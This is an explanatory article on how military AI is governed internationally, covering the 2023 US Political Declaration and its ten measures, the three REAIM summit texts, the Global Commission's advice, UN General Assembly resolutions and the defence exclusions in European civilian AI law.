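# The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, the REAIM Summits and the UN Talks on Military AI

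## Why military AI is discussed separately from civilian AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift surveillance images, suggest targets, plan supplies, defend computer networks and guide weapons. Since 2023, governments have discussed these uses in meetings and texts separate from the laws on civilian AI. The main texts are the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November; the documents from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026; and a series of United Nations General Assembly resolutions. None of these texts is binding under international law.

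Military AI is discussed separately from civilian AI for legal and historical reasons. European lawmakers wrote their civilian AI rules under treaties that leave defence largely to national governments. Diplomats spent years discussing autonomous weapons before they turned to other military uses of AI.

### Three discussions

Civilian AI law covers products, services and public administration. Europe's two binding instruments of this kind are the Artificial Intelligence Act of the European Union (EU), in force since August 2024, and a convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more member states than the EU.

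The autonomous weapons talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty that restricts particular weapons. An autonomous weapon system is usually described as one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human action. Informal meetings began in 2014, and a group of governmental experts has led the work since 2017. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the group's central question as whether these weapons need new regulation, binding or otherwise.

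Most military AI is not an autonomous weapon. For example, a program might scan drone footage and give an officer a list of buildings that may shelter fighters. The officer then picks one and orders a strike. The program may have influenced the decision more than anything else did, but a person chose the target, so the system is not an autonomous weapon. It is an AI decision-support system, which is part of a newer discussion that also covers AI in intelligence, command, logistics, training and cyber defence. When the UN secretary-general asked for views on these uses, many of the replies placed the greatest risks where AI supports decisions to use force, as in this example.

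The UN General Assembly set the scope of this newer subject in a December 2024 resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024). States noted that the text "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain" and asked the secretary-general for a report "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". A year later the Assembly decided to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to all UN members. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, treat the recent UN discussions as a new forum on the subject.

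The boundary between the military AI talks and the weapons talks is less firm than the resolution suggests. States in the CCW still disagree about which functions make a weapon autonomous, and a small change in the operator's role can move the same equipment from one discussion to the other.

### How civilian rules leave armed forces out

The AI Act places heavy duties on companies that provide "high-risk" systems. These companies must train the systems on data that meet quality criteria and write technical documentation that lets authorities check compliance. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not cover AI systems that anyone supplies or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether in their original or a modified form. The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers private contractors as well as ministries.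 It also covers systems that never enter the EU market, if their output is used in the EU only for those purposes.

This wording comes from *Article 2 Scope*, an unofficial consolidation of the Act as amended in July 2026 by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not the military exclusion.

The word "exclusively" matters for software sold to both civilian and military customers. If a company sells the same image-analysis tool to insurers and to an air force, it has to meet the Act's requirements because of the civilian sale, but the air force's use of the tool is exempt. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, also exempts military use of a tool that was sold only for civilian purposes and later adopted by a military. The clause is harder to apply to national security than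 to armies. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* notes that national security, which the clause excludes from the Act, is difficult in practice to distinguish from public security, which the clause does not mention. Negotiators settled the clause only in the final stage of their talks.

*Recital 24*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the lawmakers' explanation for excluding defence. They cited Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the responsibility of each member state. They added that public international law already governs defence policy and is therefore "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI.

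Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) excludes defence without conditions: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Under Article 3(2), a state also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights obligations, and respect democratic institutions. The European Commission (2025) linked the defence exclusion to the Council of Europe's Statute, which suggests that the drafters inherited it more than they chose it. Other human rights treaties still bind the armed forces of the states that joined them.

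The UN separates military from civilian AI even though it deals with both. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess research on AI each year, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet companies and other interested groups. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) states that the work of both is "limited to the non-military domain". The Dialogue's agenda includes "robust human oversight" of AI systems. Human oversight is also the central question about military AI, but the mandate does not let governments use the Dialogue to discuss oversight of targeting software, or let the panel cover military AI in its yearly assessment.

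Excluding military uses may have made agreement easier. The Assembly adopted the terms of the panel and the Dialogue without a vote, whereas some states have voted against its resolutions on military AI. But the exclusion does not guarantee consensus. In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft on AI governance that also left out military uses. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), reported 42 abstentions; EconoTimes, in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), reported 47 and noted objections from the United States and the EU.

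The EU has begun to bring military and civilian AI together in its promotion of the technology, although the legal exclusion remains. Its October 2025 strategy for spreading the use of AI names defence as one of 11 flagship sectors, which Bruun and colleagues regard as a departure from the EU's habit of keeping the two apart.

### What international humanitarian law requires

The EU's lawmakers deferred to public international law, which for a state at war is mainly international humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict. States set it out in treaties, most importantly the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977, and much of it binds every state as customary law.

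The rules on attacks in international humanitarian law rest on distinction, proportionality and precaution. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits attacking a lawful target when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

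These rules apply whatever the weapon, so they cover military AI. The General Assembly affirmed this in its 2024 resolution, for every stage from design to decommissioning. AI might also help armies comply with the rules. The legal note *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) quotes a speech in which the US official Mallory Stewart argued that better data analysis could help commanders avoid unintended engagements and reduce civilian casualties. But a faulty system could mark civilians as lawful targets or lead to disproportionate force, according to the note.

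The rules are difficult to apply because words such as "excessive" and "feasible" require an assessment of particular circumstances. Under the law, people are expected to make that assessment and answer for it. The CCW experts agreed in 2019 that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", but they have not agreed on how much of the assessment a machine may perform.

Humanitarian law also regulates the development of software less fully than its use in an attack. The First Additional Protocol obliges its parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful, but supply-planning software or an intelligence database may not count as a weapon. Humanitarian law has no equivalent to the AI Act's detailed duties on training data and documentation. Its rules on attacks apply only in armed conflict, while armies use a good deal of AI in peacetime. The EU's argument for deferring to international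 law is therefore good for the conduct of attacks but rather weak for how armed forces build, test and buy their systems.

### Binding and non-binding texts

A treaty binds the states that consent to it, and a state that breaks it bears legal responsibility. When states endorse a non-binding text, they declare political support but take on no obligation under international law, so a state that ignores it risks only criticism and lost trust. The verbs usually show whether a text is binding. Each party to the Council of Europe convention "shall adopt or maintain" measures to protect human rights, while the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI "encourages" states to assess the implications of the technology.

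Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations to governments, but they direct the UN's own staff, so the same resolution could oblige the secretary-general to produce a report while leaving states free to do nothing. A government can make non-binding principles binding at home by writing them into national law or military orders.

Supporters of non-binding texts, including the United States, argue that existing international law already regulates military AI and that armed forces need flexible guidance on how to follow it. Many other states and campaign groups want a treaty on autonomous weapons that would develop the law as well as apply it. Guidance may be enough if the existing rules are clear, but if states interpret them differently, a text that refers back to "applicable international law" leaves each state with its own interpretation.

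### Three ways of deciding

The host governments of a REAIM summit choose whom to invite. Russia, for example, received no invitation to the summit in The Hague. Each state decides whether to endorse the resulting text, and no state can veto it.

The First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, decides by majority vote, with one vote for each UN member. It then recommends the drafts it approves to the General Assembly for a second vote in plenary. In 2024 the committee approved the first draft resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States supported the 2024 resolution but opposed its successor in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use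 of AI*. The successor still passed, but it does not legally bind the United States or the states that voted for it.

The CCW works by consensus, so any participating state can block a text. The experts' mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". By 2023, a clear majority of states had long favoured a binding instrument, but the consensus rule had kept the results modest. The rule does ensure that China, Russia and the United States have all accepted any text that is adopted, which neither a summit nor a majority vote can do. The CCW could also produce a new protocol, which would bind the states that joined it.

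### Timeline, February 2023 to December 2026

The table sets the civilian instruments beside the military ones.

| Date | Name | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | First REAIM summit and its call to action | The Hague |
| 16 February 2023 | Political Declaration, first version | United States, at the REAIM summit |
| 9 November 2023 | Political Declaration, revised version | United States |
| 22 December 2023 | Resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons | UN General Assembly |
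| 13 June 2024 | Artificial Intelligence Act (civilian) | European Union |
| 5 September 2024 | Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (civilian) | Council of Europe |
| September 2024 | Second REAIM summit | Seoul |
| 2 December 2024 | Resolution 79/62 on autonomous weapons | UN General Assembly |
| 24 December 2024 | Resolution 79/239 on military AI | UN General Assembly |
| 11 February 2025 | Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI enabled Weapon Systems | AI Action Summit, Paris |
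| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 on the scientific panel and Global Dialogue (civilian) | UN General Assembly |
| 1 December 2025 | Resolutions 80/57 on autonomous weapons and 80/58 on military AI; resolution on AI in nuclear command and control | UN General Assembly |
| February 2026 | Third REAIM summit | A Coruña |
| June 2026 | Informal exchanges on military AI | United Nations, Geneva |
| November 2026 (scheduled) | Seventh Review Conference | CCW |
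| December 2026 (scheduled) | Plenary vote on the Russian draft on AI governance (civilian) | UN General Assembly |

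## What the Political Declaration asks of states

The Political Declaration consists of ten measures for developing, deploying and using military AI, six follow-up commitments, and loose definitions of AI and autonomy. The United States drew most of it from rules it had already written for its own armed forces. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* traces the approach to the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy and its 2020 ethical principles (responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability). NATO later adopted similar principles. In January 2023 the Pentagon updated Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. These documents aim to make military AI safer to use rather than to prohibit it.

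Bonnie Jenkins, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, announced the first version of the declaration at the REAIM summit in The Hague on 16 February 2023. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, called it an attempt to undermine work towards a treaty. The Arms Control Association published a mixed assessment, *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023). The United States had announced no endorsing states by late October, but on 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates the revised text to 9 November.

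The commentary by Steene and Jenks (2023), *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, is the best guide to what the drafters meant. It goes through the revised text paragraph by paragraph and appears on the website of the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the Declaration, but Chris Jenks, an Army adviser on the law of war, did not. Both openly promote the Declaration, so their commentary is better evidence of the drafters' intentions than of whether the measures work.

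### What counts as military AI

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* defines AI as a machine's capacity to do work that would normally take human intelligence. Its examples are finding patterns, learning from experience, reaching conclusions, predicting and generating recommendations. An AI application may steer a physical machine or operate "purely in the digital realm". The Declaration describes autonomy as "a spectrum" that involves a system operating without further human intervention after activation.

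The endorsing states acknowledge that people interpret AI and autonomy differently, and they present both definitions only as ways the concepts "may be understood". A government that uses a narrower definition at home could therefore exclude some of its software from the measures without openly contradicting the text.

Still, the intended scope is very wide. Steene and Jenks warn against reading "military AI capabilities" as a euphemism for autonomous weapons. The phrase also covers decision-support systems, the processing of intelligence and surveillance data, and software for payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion. A program that gives an officer a list of buildings to strike is included, even though a person picks the target. Before the endorsing states first met, Breaking Defense cited two real systems that help designate targets, the American Project Maven and the Israeli Gospel,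 as examples of the technology the Declaration addresses.

The Declaration has to suit both payroll programs and targeting systems, which helps to explain why six of its ten measures use the word "appropriate" or "appropriately".

### The ten measures

The measures, lettered A to J, set out what states "should" do, and none addresses the companies that build the systems. Under Measure A, the general one, states should ensure that their military organisations adopt and implement the principles. Steene and Jenks take this to mean that endorsement involves practical work inside the armed forces as well as a political statement.

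Under Measure B, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to ensure that they will use military AI consistently with their obligations, in particular under international humanitarian law. In a legal review, lawyers examine a system before its use and assess whether forces could use it lawfully. Reviews are only an example, and a state could instead choose other steps, such as the legal training and channels for reporting violations that Steene and Jenks mention. The First Additional Protocol requires its parties to review new weapons, but Measure B does not extend that duty to software that is not a weapon.

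The second half of measure B goes beyond compliance. States should "consider" how AI could help them implement humanitarian law and better protect civilians. According to Steene and Jenks, this includes protection greater than the law requires. States can meet this provision by considering these uses of AI, even if they then take no action.

Under measure C, senior officials should "effectively and appropriately" oversee military AI with "high-consequence applications", including weapons. The text does not define high consequence. The measure covers a system's development and deployment. The drafters deliberately left out its use, which they thought other measures covered. Steene and Jenks give as a model Directive 3000.09, which requires senior Pentagon officials to review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, with some exceptions. For targeting software,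 such oversight would mean that a senior official approves the program's introduction, while lower-ranking officers decide on particular strikes.

Measure D asks states to take "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias", without naming a stage or a responsible person. The drafters modelled it on the Pentagon's equity principle. They chose "minimize" because nobody can eliminate bias entirely, and "unintended" because armed forces want some biases. For example, a program that screens candidates for promotion might purposely favour people with language skills. These explanations are reasonable for personnel software, but in targeting, a biased system can misidentify civilians as combatants, and the text does not specify how much remaining bias is too much.

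Measure E says "relevant personnel" should exercise "appropriate care" in developing, deploying and using military AI, which leaves each state to decide who must be careful and how careful they must be. Steene and Jenks explain that the measure says "relevant" because different people work on a system at different stages. They add that appropriate care in armed conflict would include obeying the law. For the development stage, they quote a 2022 Pentagon strategy that describes care as considering and reducing risks from the outset while keeping development at the pace the department needs.

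Under Measure F, the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation used to develop a system should be "transparent to and auditable by" relevant defence personnel. When a contractor trains the system, this implies that the armed forces must obtain enough of the contractor's records to check its work. Steene and Jenks state that the drafters did not intend audits by anyone outside a state's own defence establishment. An endorsing state can therefore comply fully without showing anything to its parliament, its allies or the UN.

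Measure G applies most directly to the officer with the list of buildings. Under it, states should train the people who use military AI or approve its use so that they "sufficiently understand" what a system can and cannot do. The training is meant to help them make "appropriate context-informed judgments" about using the system and to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and approve its recommendations without thinking. Steene and Jenks expect a good understanding of the system to reduce that bias, but they offer no evidence that it does so when an officer has little time. The measure covers the officer's training but leaves the conditions in which the officer decides to the armed forces. It does not require a minimum time for each decision, a second source of information, or a right to refuse the recommendation.

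Under measure H, states should give each system "explicit, well-defined uses" and engineer it to fulfil them. Under measure I, they should test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses and throughout its life. If a system keeps learning after deployment, they should also ensure, for example by monitoring it, that its critical safety features have not deteriorated. Measure I depends on measure H because testers need to know what a system is for before they can find out whether it works. For example, image-recognition software that passes a test over open desert may still fail in a crowded city. Steene and Jenks want testing to be more rigorous when the consequences of failure are greater.

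Measure H is not qualified by "appropriate" or "relevant", and it may be one of the harder measures to satisfy. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many tasks their developers never planned. Mallory Stewart, then the State Department official responsible for arms control, told Breaking Defense in 2024 that defining a system's mission "sounds very basic". The article added that it is easy to get wrong in practice. Stewart gave a civilian example, in which courts had fined lawyers who used ChatGPT to write briefs that cited invented cases.

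Under measure J, states should have "appropriate safeguards" against failure, "such as" the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The safeguard could be a person with an off switch, but it could also be automatic. Steene and Jenks give the example of self-destruct systems on space rockets, which react faster than a human controller could. Measure J covers only unintended behaviour. If commanders deliberately set a targeting program to accept a high error rate, the program would be working as intended, and any objection would have to be based on measure B and the law behind it.

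The drafters defend these qualifiers on the grounds that safeguards should be proportionate to risk, with strict ones where a failure would be serious and lighter ones where it would be trivial. That is a sensible rule for engineers, since a fixed standard would probably be excessive for payroll software or inadequate for weapons. But each state assesses the risk of its own systems. Suppose two air forces buy the same program for recommending targets. One tests it for a year on images from the region where it expects to fight, and the other relies on the manufacturer's results. Both could describe their testing as "appropriate and rigorous", and the Declaration gives nobody the authority to contradict them.

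### What changed between February and November 2023

The February version contained twelve practices, reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The drafters later reduced the list to ten by deleting a practice on nuclear weapons and moving one on continued discussions into the follow-up commitments. They also reworded most of the remaining practices.

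| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on their use | No provision |
| Care by personnel | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care", without that phrase |
| Principles for armed forces | Adopt, publish and implement principles | Adopt and implement "these principles" |
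| Legal compliance | "Effective steps" so that states "only" use AI lawfully | "Appropriate steps"; no "only" |
| Protection of civilians | No separate provision | Consider how AI could improve it |
| Senior oversight | "All" high-consequence capabilities | No "all"; oversight to be effective and appropriate |
| Audit | Auditable methods, data and documents | Transparent to and auditable by relevant defence personnel |
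| Over-reliance on the machine | No mention | Training to reduce automation bias |
| Disengaging or deactivating | Build the ability into systems | Safeguards "such as" that ability |
| Exports | Discuss how to apply the practices to them | No provision |

The deletions are the most important changes. The deleted practice on nuclear weapons was the only one that reserved a particular kind of decision for people. The practice on care no longer mentions "human judgment", but measure G still refers to the judgments that trained personnel make. The provision on exports only asked states to discuss the matter, but without it the Declaration contains nothing about what a state should expect of foreign armed forces that buy its systems.

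Smaller changes also gave states more discretion. The February preamble called on states to apply the measures "across the life cycle" of a system (U.S. Department of State, 2023), which in November became "at relevant stages throughout the life cycle". The November text also lists the ability to shut a system down as an example of a safeguard, where the February text had made it a design requirement.

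The revision improved the text in places. It added passages on automation bias and civilian protection, which address problems that arise when AI supports decisions to use force. The revised preamble requires compliance with all applicable international law, where the earlier one mentioned only humanitarian law, so it also covers AI that armed forces use in peacetime. The change to the principles for armed forces was only partly an improvement. In November, states accepted a common set instead of writing their own, as the February text had allowed, but that measure no longer required them to publish anything.

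The definition of AI also changed. In a February version that DefenseScoop quotes, the examples ended with "taking action". The November examples end with generating recommendations, and a separate sentence covers AI that guides physical systems. The scope is about the same, but the new wording describes decision-support software more directly.

The reasons for these changes are only partly known. Steene and Jenks explain many of the November qualifiers but none of the deletions, for which no official account appears to exist. The United States probably accepted a softer text to gain endorsers, though which government asked for which change is not public. The first text had no announced endorsers after eight months, while the second had dozens within days, and Steene and Jenks credit allies and partners with helping to produce it. Harris announced the 32 endorsements before the date of the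 revised text, so governments had probably settled the wording in advance. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the new endorsers as the most important part of the update. *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, a Pentagon news item by Vergun from that November, puts their number at 47.

### Follow-up without inspection

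The Declaration switches from "should" to "will" for the follow-up commitments. Endorsing states will implement the measures, make their commitment public, release "appropriate information" about implementation, and support other efforts towards responsible and lawful use of military AI. They will also keep talking to one another, refine the measures or add new ones, and promote them to other countries. According to MeriTalk's summary, states were already to implement the practices, commit to them publicly and promote them abroad under the February version.

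"Will" is firmer than "should", but it creates no legal obligation, and the Declaration provides no way to check whether a state has kept its word. It sets no deadline for implementation, has no format or schedule for reports and no secretariat to receive them, and does not provide for inspections, complaints or sanctions. Each state decides what information is appropriate to release, and only its own defence personnel need to be able to audit its systems. Other endorsing states would therefore find it hard to notice a failure, let alone respond to one.

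Meetings were supposed to supply some of the missing pressure. The endorsing states held their first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland. *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), by CISSM, the university centre that co-hosted the meeting, reports that 161 representatives of 60 countries attended, some of them online. Fourteen of the countries had not endorsed the declaration and came as observers, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands, among others, described how they were putting the principles into practice. Pentagon staff presented their Responsible AI Toolkit, a public set of online tools for applying such principles. Participants repeatedly discussed unintended bias, including the danger that it could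 lead to noncombatants being misidentified.

The plenary also set up three working groups for the following year:

| Working group | Leaders | Subjects | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Austria | Legal review, senior officials, bias | B, C, D |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Care, auditable documentation, training | E, F, G |
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Defined uses, testing, safeguards | H, I, J |

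The United States chose the most technical group because Pentagon officials thought they had the most to contribute there. Austria has long pressed for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and evidently saw its work on the Declaration as compatible with that goal.

Governments met in private. Stewart defended this as a way for officials to discuss their difficulties frankly with other governments, whereas REAIM summits also admit campaigners and companies. Frank discussion may well help a ministry that is writing its first AI policy, but private meetings prevent outsiders from telling which states brought real plans. The organisers did not intend the meetings as peer review. A State Department official told Breaking Defense that the United States wanted annual plenaries to continue indefinitely, hosted by different endorsing states, with workshops and wargames in between. The smaller meetings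 would report to the plenary, which would then set the next year's agenda.

The second plenary was due in 2025, at a place still to be decided. There is no known official record of it, or of any other meeting under the Declaration since January 2025. UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is a recording of a side event at which endorsing states presented their expert exchanges and training activities, but it is undated, so the event may have taken place earlier. The working groups may have continued to meet without leaving a public record, but a plenary of more than fifty governments would normally produce at least a press release, so the plenary probably did not happen.

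### Whether the United States still stands by the text

President Joe Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for international AI norms and required that strategy to advance the Declaration's measures. The deadline fell after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

Trump ended that instruction, the known presidential order to act on the Declaration abroad, on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance" without mentioning the Declaration. The rescission probably does not cancel the American endorsement, because the United States endorsed the Declaration a year before Biden issued his memorandum.

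At home, the new memorandum keeps some of the Declaration's substance. It requires national security agencies to test their AI, train personnel in its capabilities and limitations, and use systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to measure J. Commanders remain accountable for meeting obligations on privacy and civil liberties. But the published text does not mention international humanitarian law or unintended bias, and it forbids only "ideological" bias. It also tells agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". This is in some tension with measure H, although the memorandum does ask agencies to choose AI that suits its intended use.

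The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, which Steene and Jenks offered as the model for senior oversight. It ordered a review of the directive every year. The Declaration does not oblige the United States to keep the senior reviews that the directive requires in their present form, so Washington could weaken them and still maintain that its oversight was "appropriate".

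American diplomats have also been silent about the Declaration at the UN. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for the First Committee on 27 October 2025, claims that the country sets the "global gold standard for responsible military use of AI" and rejects control of AI by international bodies. The United States' *Explanation of vote* against that year's resolution on military AI welcomes engagement with other nations "outside the UN". It cites the Pentagon's ethical principles and its policy on autonomous weapons but not the Declaration, which would have been the obvious example of such engagement, since the United States wrote it outside the UN.

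These documents neither withdraw nor reaffirm the American endorsement. Because the Declaration has no procedure for withdrawal, a government that loses interest can stop mentioning it. Outside experts already write about the work partly in the past tense. Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, published after the A Coruña summit in February 2026, suggests that REAIM could take over some of the training and assistance "previously done" under the Declaration. Endorsing states can still use the text, but the United States, which launched it, no longer appears to be leading the effort.

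## What the three REAIM summits agreed

The REAIM summit series passes from one host government to the next, whereas the Political Declaration depends heavily on the United States, which wrote it. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series in 2023, and it has produced three texts: the Call to Action in The Hague, the Blueprint for Action in Seoul and Pathways to Action in A Coruña. Each is more specific than the one before, but all are phrased as invitations, and none provides a way to check what endorsing states do.

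### Who runs REAIM and who attends

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first summit, with South Korea as co-host. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) counted about 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, civil society organisations, universities and think tanks. South Korea hosted the second summit and Spain the third. Regional consultations in 2024 and 2025 informed the process. Kenya hosted the African consultations, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, which advises the summit hosts.

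Only governments can endorse the Declaration, whereas companies, researchers and campaigners can also support the REAIM texts.

The two initiatives also differ in purpose. The Declaration lists measures for armed forces to implement. In its latest text, REAIM (2026) describes itself as a "State-led, multistakeholder initiative" meant to "incubate and nurture ideas" and to complement other efforts. Its texts therefore address companies and universities as well as ministries, and many paragraphs concern research, training and further discussion.

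REAIM is not fully open, since the hosts decide which states to invite. HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, notes that critics consider it less inclusive and less legitimate than the UN, and that it has not yet built institutions that could sustain coordination between summits. At the first summit, China recommended working through the UN, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*.

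### The Call to Action (The Hague, 2023)

The first 16 of the Call to Action's 25 paragraphs set out shared views, and the other nine contain the call itself. The document was new mainly in its scope. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a text that covers military AI in general and does not contain the word "weapon".

In REAIM (2023), the participants recognised that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend and anticipate" the effects of military AI. They also said that armed forces may fall behind their rivals if they adopt AI too slowly, and may cause "inadvertent harm" if they adopt it before enough research and testing, but they did not rank the two dangers.

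Paragraphs 6 and 12 deal most directly with human responsibility. Under paragraph 6, participants will work to ensure that "humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions when using AI". Paragraph 12 stresses safeguards and human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". Paragraph 13 adds that military users should "sufficiently understand" their systems, a phrase also used in the Declaration's measure on training.

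Under paragraph 6, the officer with the list of buildings remains accountable for the strike, but according to paragraph 12, that officer may have too little time to check the list. The text does not explain how to reconcile the two, so an officer could be held accountable for a decision they had no real chance to assess.

Paragraph 19 of the Call to Action invites states to develop "national frameworks, strategies and principles" on responsible military AI. Other paragraphs encourage governments to share lessons and train people, researchers to propose practical methods, and companies to share their policies as far as national security and commercial confidentiality allow. The Call to Action does not specify what a national framework should contain or set a deadline for it, so a government could respond with a short statement of general principles.

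According to the South China Morning Post, human rights experts and academics complained that the text was not legally binding and left out concerns such as AI-guided drones. *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (Teeratanabodee, 2023) called it a significant international effort with several limitations. The criticism is accurate, but the vagueness probably helped persuade both the United States and China to endorse the text. They have not endorsed the same REAIM text since.

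### The Blueprint for Action (Seoul, 2024)

The Blueprint has 20 paragraphs on how military AI affects international security, how to use it responsibly, and how to govern it in future. It is more precise than the Call to Action about technology and law. Paragraph 4 lists "high impact applications" that may deserve particular attention: AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat operations, and AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations (REAIM, 2024). The list covers the officer's targeting program but not payroll software. The Declaration has no comparable list.

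Paragraph 7 of the Blueprint names the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law, while the Call to Action mentioned only international law in general. The Blueprint also says more about dangers between states, including an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict. Paragraph 5 calls for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a subject the Declaration had dropped the year before.

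The provisions on human responsibility are in paragraph 9. Under point (c), "responsibility and accountability can never be transferred to machines", which closely follows what the CCW experts agreed in 2019. Point (e) calls for "appropriate human involvement", including "appropriate measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". No earlier REAIM text had mentioned human judgment or control. But the wording is loose, because a measure can "relate to" human control without ensuring it, and each state decides what is appropriate.

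Point (f) adds that relevant personnel should be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" what AI systems produce. Trust is an odd item on that list, given the Declaration's concern about automation bias. The first three abilities are more useful because they would help personnel decide whether trust is justified.

The Blueprint sets out more measures for states than the Call to Action did. Paragraph 8 stresses national strategies, standards and policies. It also includes legislation where appropriate, which the Call to Action did not mention. Paragraph 11 encourages effective legal reviews, measures to build confidence between states, and exchanges of good practice. Paragraph 10 lists subjects for further discussion, including testing protocols, national oversight and continuous monitoring.

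The strongest verb in the Blueprint is "commit", which appears three times, each time for more discussion or cooperation: on measures for responsible AI, on helping states build expertise, and on continuing the dialogue. These commitments are not quite promises, because the sentence introducing the Blueprint's 20 paragraphs only "invites" states and others to do what the paragraphs describe. The Blueprint also states, in paragraph 12, that work on responsible AI need not "hamper" research and innovation.

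### The Global Commission's advice (2025)

At the first summit, the Dutch foreign ministry launched a Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain to advise governments, armed forces and industry. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired its 17 commissioners, who included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell. HCSS served as its secretariat. Government ministries commented on the work before publication, including those of Spain and Kenya, the hosts of the third and fourth summits.

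GC REAIM published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. The title refers to the idea that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage, and also into the institutions that use it. The reason is that users may be unable to fix a flaw that developers leave in the system.

The commission set out three guiding principles:

1. The development and use of military AI must comply with international law, guided by widely shared ethical principles.
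2. Design, development and testing must follow a structured process throughout a system's life, and engineers must build systems so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators".
3. Institutions must help the people involved to make informed decisions, through continuous training and through design features that improve understanding and oversight.

The second principle would be unfair to operators without the third. The commissioners warn that fast and complex systems may turn people into "mere rubber stampers", and they argue that people cannot take responsibility unless they know enough about the facts and the likely consequences. In their view, armed forces must therefore make sure an officer is able to judge before they hold that officer accountable. This partly solves the problem in the Call to Action.

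The commission is less convincing on how AI has performed in war. It refers to "repeated failures" to comply with humanitarian law, particularly in AI-assisted targeting, including cases in which systems misclassified civilians. The supporting footnotes cite a 2021 book chapter by one of the commissioners and a worldwide review of AI policies, neither of which is a study of particular strikes.

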